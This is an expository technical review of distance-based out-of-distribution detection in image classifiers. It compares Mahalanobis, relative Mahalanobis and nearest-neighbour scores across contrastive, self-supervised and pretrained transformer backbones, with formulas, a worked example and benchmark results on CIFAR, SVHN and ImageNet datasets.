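# Pretrained and self-supervised features for distance-based detection of unfamiliar images

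## How distance in feature space is used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that belong to none of an image classifier's classes. Different research communities call it novelty detection, anomaly detection or open-set recognition. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among its classes for every image, so it cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of them. An OOD detector flags such images, and the system can then pass them to a person or decline to make a prediction, two of the uses described in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023).

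A distance-based detector uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, or a point in feature space. Images of the known classes occupy certain regions of this space, and the detector flags any image that falls far from them. Since about 2020, researchers have made these detectors much better, largely by changing the network while keeping the distance formulas simple. Some trained the network with contrastive methods, and others used large models already trained on millions of images. Researchers still disagree about why the detectors improved. The new networks may represent images better, they may simply be bigger, or their training data may have included the "unfamiliar" images.

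### From an image to a decision

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier that knows sunflowers and turtles and is given a photograph of a car. Sunflowers and turtles are the in-distribution (ID) data, the classes the detector treats as familiar. The car is an outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A network called the backbone converts the photograph $x$ to a feature vector $z=f(x)$, which researchers usually read off just before the classification layer. For the mid-sized backbones in this literature, the vector holds some 500 to 1,000 numbers. A scoring function then reduces the vector to a single number $s(x)$, which is higher for stranger images, and the detector flags the photograph if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$.

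Choosing the threshold requires only familiar images, so nobody has to guess beforehand what the outliers will look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that a high share of familiar images, typically 95%, is classified as familiar.

Class membership decides what counts as an outlier. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a blurred picture of a dog is still in-distribution for a classifier whose classes include dogs. A car is an outlier if cars are not among those classes, even if the backbone was previously trained on a hundred thousand pictures of cars. Much of the dispute concerns this difference between the classifier's list of familiar classes and the backbone's training history.

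Feature vectors are used because two older approaches have weaknesses. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed that this confidence tends to be lower on outliers, which makes it useful for ranking images, but that its absolute value can be very misleading. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The other approach models the probability of the raw pixels and rejects improbable images. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that strong generative models of everyday objects often assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to the objects themselves, as Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution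 Detection*.

### Near and far outliers, and how to count errors

Near-OOD inputs resemble the familiar classes, which makes them much harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from those classes. In a medical example from Winkens and colleagues, a diagnostic system will often encounter patients with atypical combinations of pathologies (near-OOD), and only rarely a completely broken sensor (far-OOD). In the first version of *OpenOOD*, a benchmark suite from 2022, near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in meaning, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different visual domain. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) still uses the same two groups.

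Most studies report AUROC, FPR95, or both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

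AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tested MSP on a network trained on ten classes of everyday objects, with house numbers as outliers. The AUROC was about 90%, which seems respectable, but at the 95% threshold the detector caught only 32% of the house numbers, an FPR95 of roughly 68%.

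Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on whether ID images or outliers are labeled "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID images as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Read literally, their FPR95 is the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers, so figures under the two conventions are not interchangeable.

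### Four distance scores

Lee and colleagues introduced the score that most later work builds on, the Mahalanobis distance (MD). It starts from the feature vectors $z_i$ of $N$ training images with class labels $y_i$. For each class $c$, with $N_c$ images, one computes a mean, and then one covariance matrix that all classes share:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

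The score of a new vector $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction weighted by the inverse of its variance:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

A difference of a given size between feature vectors counts for more in a direction where familiar images hardly vary. The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity, because with 500 training images per class and 1,000 numbers per vector, a separate matrix for each class could not be inverted.

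Lee and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for their score. If every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier, so they conjectured that the features of a trained classifier might follow such distributions. But a softmax classifier does not require Gaussian features, and the features often aren't Gaussian. Sun and colleagues tested theirs for normality and rejected it. Lee and colleagues' score still raised AUROC from about 90% to 94% on the house-number test and cut FPR95 from 68% to 45%. Two refinements, a small perturbation of the input and a combination of scores from several layers, brought further gains. Later studies have mostly dropped these refinements and use only the last feature layer.

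Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, removed the classes from the formula altogether. Their label-free version, which they call marginal, fits a single Gaussian to all ID data, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and overall covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

On the same house-number test, it reached an AUROC of 93.92%, which matches the class-based score to two decimal places. This is some evidence against the idea that MD works by measuring how well an image fits a class.

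The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) combines the two. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract the label-free distance from the class distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right]-\mathrm{MD}_0(z).$$

Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the vector is under the best-fitting class with how probable it is under a general background of familiar images.

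The nearest-neighbor score (kNN) assumes no distribution at all. Sun and colleagues first scale every feature vector to length one, $\tilde z=z/\lVert z\rVert$, then measure the ordinary distance from the new vector to each training vector and keep the $k$-th smallest:

$$s_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x)=\lVert \tilde z-\tilde z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

They used $k=50$ for a dataset with ten classes and $k=200$ for one with a hundred. The detector needs more storage than MD because it has to keep the vectors of all the training images, while MD keeps only the class means and one matrix.

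MD and RMD need class labels for the ID images, while label-free MD and kNN do not. Even when the score needs no labels, the quality of the backbone's features may still depend heavily on them. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) applied the same kNN score to features learned with and without ID labels, and the features learned with labels usually gave better detection. MSP requires more than any of these four scores because it needs a trained classification layer. Distance scores can run on a pretrained network without one, which is one reason they became the standard way to study pretrained features.

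### A worked example in two dimensions

A numerical example shows the difference between MD and RMD. Suppose the feature vectors have two coordinates, and one class is centered at the origin with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$. The ID data as a whole is also centered at the origin, but its covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(16,\,0.25)$. The variance along the first axis is 16 rather than 4 because other classes lie far out along that axis. (Two small classes centered at 12 and −12, each with 1/24 of the data, would produce this covariance.) The classes do not differ along the second axis.

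| Point | Squared distance to the class | Squared distance to all data | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 16/4 = 4 | 16/16 = 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/0.25 = 4 | 0 |

The points (4, 0) and (0, 1) both have an MD of 4, because each lies two standard deviations from the class mean. Only (4, 0) stands out under RMD, because it is unusually far from the mean along the axis that separates the classes. The point (0, 1) is unusual in a direction unrelated to class, so the same 4 appears in both terms of RMD and cancels. The terms cancel at any distance in that direction, so even (0, 10), with an MD of 400, has an RMD of zero.

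Whether that trade-off helps depends on the outliers. Ren and colleagues examined a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 as near-OOD inputs. The outliers differed from ID images in the 120 directions of largest variance but looked just like them in the many remaining directions. Because MD adds up all directions, the contributions from those remaining directions obscured the useful ones. Subtracting the background distance raised AUROC from 75% to 81%.

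Kamoi and Kobayashi had found nearly the reverse for far-OOD inputs. They split the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 classifier into the nine with the most variance and all the others. Using only the top nine gave the classifier's full 94.1% accuracy, while using only the others gave 20.5%. But the others were better for detecting images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 94% compared with 88% for the top nine. RMD discards much of the information in these lower-variance directions, so its advantage on near-OOD inputs doesn't guarantee an advantage on far-OOD inputs.

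### Kinds of pretraining

Every score above assumes an already trained backbone. Pretraining means training the backbone on a large general collection of images before the user chooses the familiar classes. The user can then freeze the backbone, leaving its weights unchanged. Linear probing trains only a linear layer on top of the frozen backbone, while fine-tuning updates the backbone on the ID data. In all these cases, the means, covariances or neighbors that the distance score needs come from the ID training images. Five kinds of pretraining recur in the literature.

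In supervised pretraining, a network learns to predict labels assigned by humans. The standard dataset is ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. Common backbones trained this way include the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, and Big Transfer (BiT), which uses an older convolutional design. The network must learn fine distinctions between species, tools or dishes to tell so many classes apart. It has therefore also been explicitly trained on a very large number of classes that a later test may present as unknown.

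Contrastive pretraining works without labels. It makes two altered versions of each image by cropping or changing the colors, then trains the network to place them close together in feature space and far from other images. The network therefore has to learn features that distinguish each image from every other, including others of the same class. SimCLR is the best-known method. A supervised variant also pulls together different images with the same label. Either can be trained on the ID data alone, so contrastive training is the only approach here that researchers can easily study without outside images.

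Self-distillation, the method used by the DINO family, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different crop of the same image. It uses no labels and does not push the features of different images apart. The teacher is a slowly updated average of past versions of the student, and extra adjustments to the teacher's output prevent both networks from producing the same output for every image. DINOv2, a larger successor, adds a training task on hidden image patches and uses a much bigger, curated image collection.

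Image-text pretraining uses captions to learn image features. CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training moves the encodings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. CLIP can classify an image without task-specific training images by comparing its encoding with those of the candidate class names. Because the training set is so large and comes from the internet, it is hard to tell which outliers were absent from it.

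Masked-image pretraining hides a large part of each picture and trains the network to fill it in. Some versions predict the missing pixels, while others, such as BEiT, predict a coded summary of the missing patches. The task encourages the network to learn how parts of a scene fit together but does not directly train it to group images by class, so there is less reason to expect its features to form clear class clusters before fine-tuning.

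Some models combine more than one kind of training. The models that Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) test in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* include CLIP models that were further trained with supervision on 12,000 ImageNet classes and then on 1,000, so a family name such as "CLIP" may not indicate all the training a model has had.

### The main test datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are datasets of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, including kinds of fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. No class appears in both, so each dataset can serve as the near-OOD test for the other. The task is harder when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set. Fort and colleagues sorted mixed images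 by hand and estimated their own AUROC at 96%, but they don't claim this is the best a person can do. The usual far-OOD test is SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

ImageNet-1K, a subset of ImageNet-21k, is the larger standard benchmark, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. With so many classes, it is difficult to judge which outliers are near in meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The "near" label, which they gave to two sets, therefore partly reflects how hard those sets were for the detectors of 2023.

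SSB-hard is the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. To build it, *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) took ImageNet-21k classes that are absent from ImageNet-1K, added up each one's distance in meaning to all 1,000 familiar classes, and chose those with the smallest totals. The version in *OpenOOD v1.5* has 49,000 images in 980 classes. Many of the images also show familiar objects because software chose the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked a sample and found familiar objects in about 42% of the images they could judge.

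They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid such errors. It is much smaller, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, mostly plants and animals, plus some foods, places and household objects. They inspected every image and removed any in which an ImageNet-1K object was even partly visible.

### Three explanations for the gains

Fort and colleagues raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from an earlier best of about 85% to 96%, using a fine-tuned ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Such a model differs from earlier ones in its training method, its size, and the number and classes of its training images. More than one of these differences may have contributed to the gain, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

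One explanation is representation quality. Winkens and colleagues argue that ordinary supervised training does not push a network to learn anything beyond what separates the labeled classes. In their illustration with points in a plane, two classes differ along the horizontal axis, and the outliers differ from both along the vertical one. A network trained only to predict the labels does not capture the vertical axis, and detection reaches an AUROC of 0.67. Contrastive training keeps both axes in the features, and AUROC rises to 1.00. If this explains the gains, a better training method should help even without any outside images in training, and two backbones of equal size trained on the same images by different methods should differ in how well they detect unfamiliar images.

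The simpler explanation is scale. Larger networks and larger pretraining datasets may produce finer features for every kind of image, whatever the training method. If so, detection should improve fairly steadily across models that share a training method and differ only in size or in the number of pretraining images, and it should matter little which classes the additional images contain. A small model trained with a sophisticated objective should still perform worse than a large one trained with a simple objective.

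The least favorable explanation for the gains is that the pretraining data may already contain the test outliers, their classes, or very similar images. The car is not on the list of sunflowers and turtles, but the backbone may have learned during pretraining to place cars in a separate region of feature space. If so, the gains should be concentrated on outlier classes that occur in the pretraining data, and should shrink if the backbone is pretrained again without those classes. They should also be weak on images that general collections rarely include, such as specialist medical scans. Overlap is a particular concern for SSB-hard because all its classes come from ImageNet-21k, so a backbone with full supervised pretraining on that collection has been trained on labeled examples of every one. Only one of NINCO's 64 classes came from ImageNet-21k, but other photographs of the same animals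 or dishes could easily appear there. A thorough test therefore has to remove whole classes, and probably closely related ones too, because deleting exact duplicates would test only the narrowest form of overlap.

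## Contrastive training with no outside data

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups trained contrastive detectors from random weights using only the ID training set. Larger pretrained models have since outperformed these detectors, but the experiments are still the cleanest test of whether a better way of learning features improves detection by itself. Because the networks were trained only on images of the familiar classes, a gain cannot be due to overlap between the pretraining data and the test outliers. Differences in network size and training time can still explain a gain, because not every group held them fixed.

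### The contrastive loss

SimCLR, the method behind most of these detectors, processes images in batches of $N$. With two altered copies of each image, that gives $2N$ copies. A small extra network $h$, called the projection head, compresses the feature vector $f(x_i)$ of each copy, and SimCLR scales the result to length one:

$$u_i=\frac{h(f(x_i))}{\lVert h(f(x_i))\rVert}.$$

If copy $j$ comes from the same image as copy $i$, the loss for copy $i$ is

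$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i^\top u_k/\tau)}.$$

The product $u_i^\top u_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The numerator grows as the two copies of one image move closer together. The denominator sums the same quantity over all $2N-1$ other copies in the batch, so it shrinks as different images move apart. Training minimizes the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

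In a batch of two images with two copies each, a copy might have a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each copy of the other image. With $\tau=0.5$, the numerator is $e^{1.8}\approx 6.05$, the other two copies add $2e^{0.2}\approx 2.44$ to the denominator, and the loss is about 0.34. With $\tau=0.1$, the same vectors give a loss of about 0.0007, and the network has almost nothing left to improve. The choice of $\tau$ also affects detection. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, and AUROC fell from 89.5% at $\tau=0.5$ to 85.5% at 0.1 and 66.7% at 0.001.

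The contrastive loss treats two photographs of trucks as different images, so the network has to encode whatever distinguishes them, perhaps the shape of the cab or the load. A detector may need such details to recognize that a new vehicle is not a truck. But the two copies of an image differ in crop and color, so the network also learns to ignore those differences, and an outlier that differs from familiar images mainly in color could become harder to detect.

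### Adding contrastive training to a classifier

Winkens and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with class labels. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, at three times its usual width, which gave feature vectors of 6,144 numbers. For 1,000 passes through the training set, the network minimized only the contrastive loss. For another 100 passes on CIFAR-10, or 200 on CIFAR-100, it minimized

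$$L=L_{\text{con}}+\lambda L_{\text{class}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda=100$. They also applied label smoothing, which trains the classifier toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label and so draws each class into a tighter cluster.

Their score is similar to MD, but it uses a separate covariance matrix for each class and adds a term for the volume of each Gaussian. With only 500 images per CIFAR-100 class, those matrices would not be invertible, and the paper doesn't explain how they handled this.

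They then removed contrastive training and label smoothing in turn, keeping the network, the image alterations and the score the same. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the familiar dataset named first.

| Training | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| Labels and label smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Labels and contrastive training | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
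| All three | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Contrastive training helps most on near-OOD inputs. But on the hardest pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, label smoothing alone gained 10 points and contrastive training alone gained 8. Label smoothing doesn't require the network to tell individual images apart and mostly changes how the classes are arranged in feature space, so richer features can explain only part of the improvement.

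The starting point of 63.9% is also very low. In the same paper, MSP reaches 77.1% on this pair, so the full method beats a plain confidence score by only 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues' original MD detector reaches 77.5%, but they tuned it using outliers. The advantage over MSP is larger on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 92.9% compared with 86.4%. FPR95 fell from 67% to 40% on that pair but only from 93% to 82% on the harder one, so the detector still accepted about four in five outliers there.

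Winkens and colleagues also examined which CIFAR-100 images contrastive training made easier to detect when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set. They trained separate classifiers on both datasets and measured how often these mistook each outlier for a familiar class. Contrastive training raised AUROC by 18 points on the most easily confused outliers. The worst remaining mistakes were mostly pickup trucks and buses, which the network could not separate from CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks.

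Another of their measurements fits the idea that ordinary training keeps useful features only by luck. They trained each network five times from different random starting weights and recorded where each outlier ranked among the familiar images. The standard deviation of an outlier's percentile rank across runs was 20.7 points when training with labels only, 10.6 with the full method, and 12.8 with label smoothing alone. The greater stability therefore isn't specific to contrastive training either.

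A larger network can also contribute to a gain, even when the training data stay the same. The full method reached 74.2% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 at the standard width and 78.9% at four times that width.

### Rotated copies as stand-in outliers

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) went further by training the network with images that serve somewhat like outliers. The method, contrasting shifted instances, first rotates every training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It then makes the usual cropped and recolored copies of each version and applies the contrastive loss to the enlarged batch. An upright horse and the same horse on its side count as different images, so training pushes their features apart. An added linear layer learns to predict each image's rotation, and its loss has the same weight as the contrastive loss.

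The basic CSI score combines two properties of the vector $v(x)$ that comes out of the projection head:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m \cos\big(v(x_m),v(x)\big)\cdot\lVert v(x)\rVert .$$

A higher value means a more familiar image, the reverse of the distance scores above. The cosine measures similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$. The length $\lVert v(x)\rVert$ also helps detection because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of familiar images. The full score repeats this comparison for all four rotations, adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct rotation, and averages over random crops and color changes.

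Trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, CSI reached an AUROC of 89.2% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers and 99.8% with SVHN. It used a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the one Winkens and colleagues used. Tack and colleagues also ran earlier label-free methods on the same network, and the strongest reached 82.3% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. That method learns to predict rotations and shifts without a contrastive loss.

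They also trained networks on labeled CIFAR-10 and scored images by each network's MSP. An ordinary classifier reached 85.8% against CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training 88.6%, and a supervised version of CSI 90.5%. Averaging the supervised CSI network's predictions over the four rotations raised its result to 92.2%. These results don't directly test distance-based detection, but they show that contrastive training also improves detection with a confidence score.

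To measure what each part of the method contributed, Tack and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as familiar and the other nine as outliers. Plain SimCLR averaged 87.9%. Pushing rotated copies away raised this to 91.6%, and adding the rotation classifier raised it to 94.3%. A network can become better at detecting outliers without becoming better at telling familiar classes apart. A linear layer trained on CIFAR-10 features classified 90.5% of images correctly with SimCLR and 90.2% with CSI.

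Some of the high far-OOD scores from this period may be inflated. Tack and colleagues found that two popular outlier sets contained artifacts from faulty resizing, which a detector could use to flag the images regardless of their content. When they corrected the resizing in one of them, a set of scene photographs called LSUN, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3%.

### Detection without labels or rotations

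Sehwag and colleagues built a simpler detector, SSD. It trains a ResNet-50 with the plain contrastive loss, uses k-means to group the training features into clusters that take the place of classes, and scores a new image by its MD to the nearest cluster. A single cluster worked best on the last layer's features, so the main results apply the label-free MD to contrastive features without dividing them into clusters.

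The comparison with ordinary training is fair in one important respect, because both networks trained for the same 500 passes. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 they tied at 90.6%, which is notable because SSD used no labels. The results for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the choice of baseline:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Score | AUROC against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | MD | 55.3% |
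| Contrastive, no labels | MD | 69.6% |
| Contrastive, with labels | MD | 72.1% |
| Ordinary, with labels | MSP | 78.0% |
| Contrastive, with labels | MSP | 78.3% |

Contrastive training improves MD's result from barely better than guessing to about 70%, but an ordinary classifier's confidence still does better than MD on either contrastive network. Much of the gain on this pair therefore comes from fixing a distance score that had worked badly. Ren and colleagues' RMD fixed it in another way and reached 81% on an ordinary network.

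SSD also did badly when ImageNet was the familiar set and the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a collection of hard natural outliers. It scored 45.2%, which is worse than guessing, while the ordinary network scored 75.5%.

One experiment suggests that the contrastive features contained useful information that the original score did not capture. Sehwag and colleagues gave the detector a few examples of the outliers, fitted another Gaussian to them, and subtracted the distance to the outliers from the distance to the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, five examples from each outlier class raised AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%, and 1,000 outliers raised it to 89.4%. This is no longer novelty detection, because the detector was given examples of the outliers. But the network had trained only on CIFAR-100, so its features must already have separated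 many of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Supervised contrastive features and nearest neighbors

The supervised contrastive loss pulls together images with the same label and pushes apart only images with different labels. Sun and colleagues applied their kNN score to features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, either with this loss or with ordinary training, and tested it on five far-OOD datasets. With the contrastive loss, average FPR95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1% and AUROC rose from 94.6% to 97.9%. However, the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs and the other for 100, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

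With ImageNet-1K as the familiar set and a ResNet-50, contrastive features again lowered kNN's average FPR95, from 54.7% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came from photographs of plants, animals and scenes, but on textures FPR95 rose from 10.9% to 15.6%.

Sun and colleagues found that kNN depends heavily on scaling the vectors to length one. Without this step, average FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points worse. This is because familiar images have longer vectors, so two of them can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Scaling removes this difference in length, which CSI instead uses as evidence that an image is familiar.

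In their near-OOD comparison, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, kNN had an FPR95 of 38.8% and MD had 45.5%, both on supervised contrastive features. kNN therefore suits these features better than MD does. The comparison includes no ordinary network, so it doesn't show what contrastive training added. The best evidence for that is the modest rise in AUROC, from 85.8% to 88.6%, that Tack and colleagues measured with MSP.

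Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, designed a loss specifically for distance-based detection. Their method, CIDER, keeps a running average direction $\mu_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, called its prototype. A compactness loss pulls each image toward the prototype of its class. A dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart:

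$$L_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\mu_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)\right).$$

The paper's example is a fox, which looks somewhat like both a cat and a dog. If the network places cats and dogs farther apart, there is more room for the fox to fall between them without being close to either.

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, the familiar set, and tested them on five mostly far-OOD datasets. Average FPR95 was 83.1% for MSP on an ordinary network, 60.2% for kNN on supervised contrastive features, and 46.9% for kNN on CIDER features. The two contrastive methods differed much less in AUROC, at 86.1% and 87.7%. Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised AUROC on LSUN from 85.8% to 96.3% but lowered it on Places365, another set of scene photographs, from 79.6% to 73.4%.

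Ming and colleagues measured how much farther, in degrees, the average near-OOD image lies from its nearest class prototype than the average familiar image does. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this margin was 7 degrees after ordinary training, 24 after supervised contrastive training and 31 with CIDER. The ordering is encouraging, but a wider average margin doesn't show how many individual outliers a detector would catch.

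The success of CIDER and supervised contrastive training, like that of label smoothing, suggests that some of the gains come from compact, well-separated classes, in addition to those from the extra information that plain contrastive training retains. CIDER's compactness loss trains the network to give images of one class similar features, so it offers no incentive to preserve the details that distinguish one truck from another. Supervised contrastive training has the same tendency.

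### Do the augmentations reveal what an outlier looks like?

These networks never process a real outlier, but people choose the alterations, and their choice could reflect knowledge about the test. This objection applies most to CSI because it treats rotated images as if they were outliers. Tack and colleagues tested six transformations in the one-class CIFAR-10 experiment. They first measured how easily a plain SimCLR detector could distinguish transformed images from originals. Then they retrained with each transformation in two ways, pulling transformed copies toward the original or pushing them away. Plain SimCLR, without any of the six, has an AUROC of 87.9%.

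| Transformation | AUROC for telling it from the original | Outlier AUROC, copies pulled together | Outlier AUROC, copies pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 76.5% | 94.3% |
| Shuffled image parts | 83.8% | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Part cut out | 79.5% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Edge filter | 69.2% | 85.0% | 88.3% |

Training the network to ignore rotation lowers AUROC by 11 points, while training it to distinguish rotated images from the originals raises it by 6. Plain SimCLR also depends on its standard alterations, and its AUROC dropped to 55.7% without random cropping.

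Tack and colleagues reply that their selection rule needs only familiar images. They train SimCLR on those images, measure which transformation is easiest to tell from the originals, and use it to create the pretend outliers. For CIFAR-10 the rule picks rotation, which does work best. The rule is less reliable for lower-ranked transformations, since cutting out part of the image ranks third for detectability but fifth for benefit. The rule's choice also changes with the data. When the familiar images were textures and the outliers were textiles, rotation hardly changed the images and made detection worse than plain SimCLR, while noise improved it.

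This is a good reply to the objection that CSI uses knowledge of the test classes, because a picture of a horse turned on its side gives a network no information about what a bus or an orange looks like. The method still relies on general knowledge about photographs, for example that they have a usual way up, and people have to list the candidate transformations. On images without a natural orientation, its advantage may disappear unless somebody supplies a better candidate.

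The objection is weaker against plain contrastive training. Zhang and colleagues later compared nearly 40 methods and found that data augmentation helps detection in general, so a contrastive network could look better merely because it trained on more heavily altered images. Winkens and colleagues had already controlled for this by training their ordinary networks with the same alterations. Contrastive training still added 4 points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 when both networks used label smoothing, which is the most conservative estimate of its effect on this pair.

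### The distance to large pretrained models

The best contrastive result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 in these studies was about 78 to 79%, compared with the 96% that Fort and colleagues reached with a pretrained transformer. The full method of Winkens and colleagues closed 14 of the 32 points between the ordinary network with MD, at 63.9%, and the transformer, and a good part of that gain came from label smoothing. It closed only about 1 of 19 points when the starting point was MSP, at 77.1%. Better training on the familiar images alone thus left a gap of some 18 points on this benchmark, attributable to larger networks, outside images or a different architecture.

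## Pretrained transformers before and after fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues closed that gap in 2021 by fine-tuning transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Near-OOD detection then seemed to need both pretraining and fine-tuning, but later studies found benchmarks on which such transformers do better without fine-tuning. This disagreement matters for explaining the gains, because a frozen backbone's features come only from pretraining, while a fine-tuned backbone's features also reflect training on the familiar classes.

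### From 85% to 96% on CIFAR

The previous best AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers was about 85%, from a classifier trained jointly with a generative model. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a mid-sized Vision Transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, on the labeled CIFAR-100 training images. They used no data augmentation during fine-tuning because the features were better without it. MD on the resulting feature vectors gave an AUROC of 95.5%. A hybrid, in which a ResNet-50 processes the image before the transformer, reached 96.2%. With the two datasets swapped, both networks reached about 98.5%.

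Most of this improvement does not depend on the distance score. MSP on the same ViT already gave 91.9%, seven points above the earlier best, and MD added less than four. MD matters more at a strict threshold. When set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, the hybrid network wrongly flagged 38% of familiar images with MSP and 19% with MD. On far-OOD inputs, the hybrid with MD reached 97.8% for house numbers and 99.0% for textures. It reached 94.0% on the scene photographs of Places365, where Winkens and colleagues had reported 82%.

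The human score of 96% is only loosely comparable to the network's scores. The person picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture, viewing 3,780 images over three sessions. This required remembering ten classes, whereas the reverse task would have required a hundred, so the closest network result is the 98.5% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The person also gave only yes-or-no answers, which usually lowers AUROC because doubtful images cannot be ranked between the clear cases.

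Some of the network's remaining errors are errors in the data. The CIFAR-10 images that MD rated most familiar included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". Cars and trucks that resembled the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100 came next, and a person might confuse them too at 32 by 32 pixels. A perfect detector would probably score somewhat below 100% on this pair of datasets, so differences of about a point among the highest scores mean little.

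### Architecture, labels and outside images

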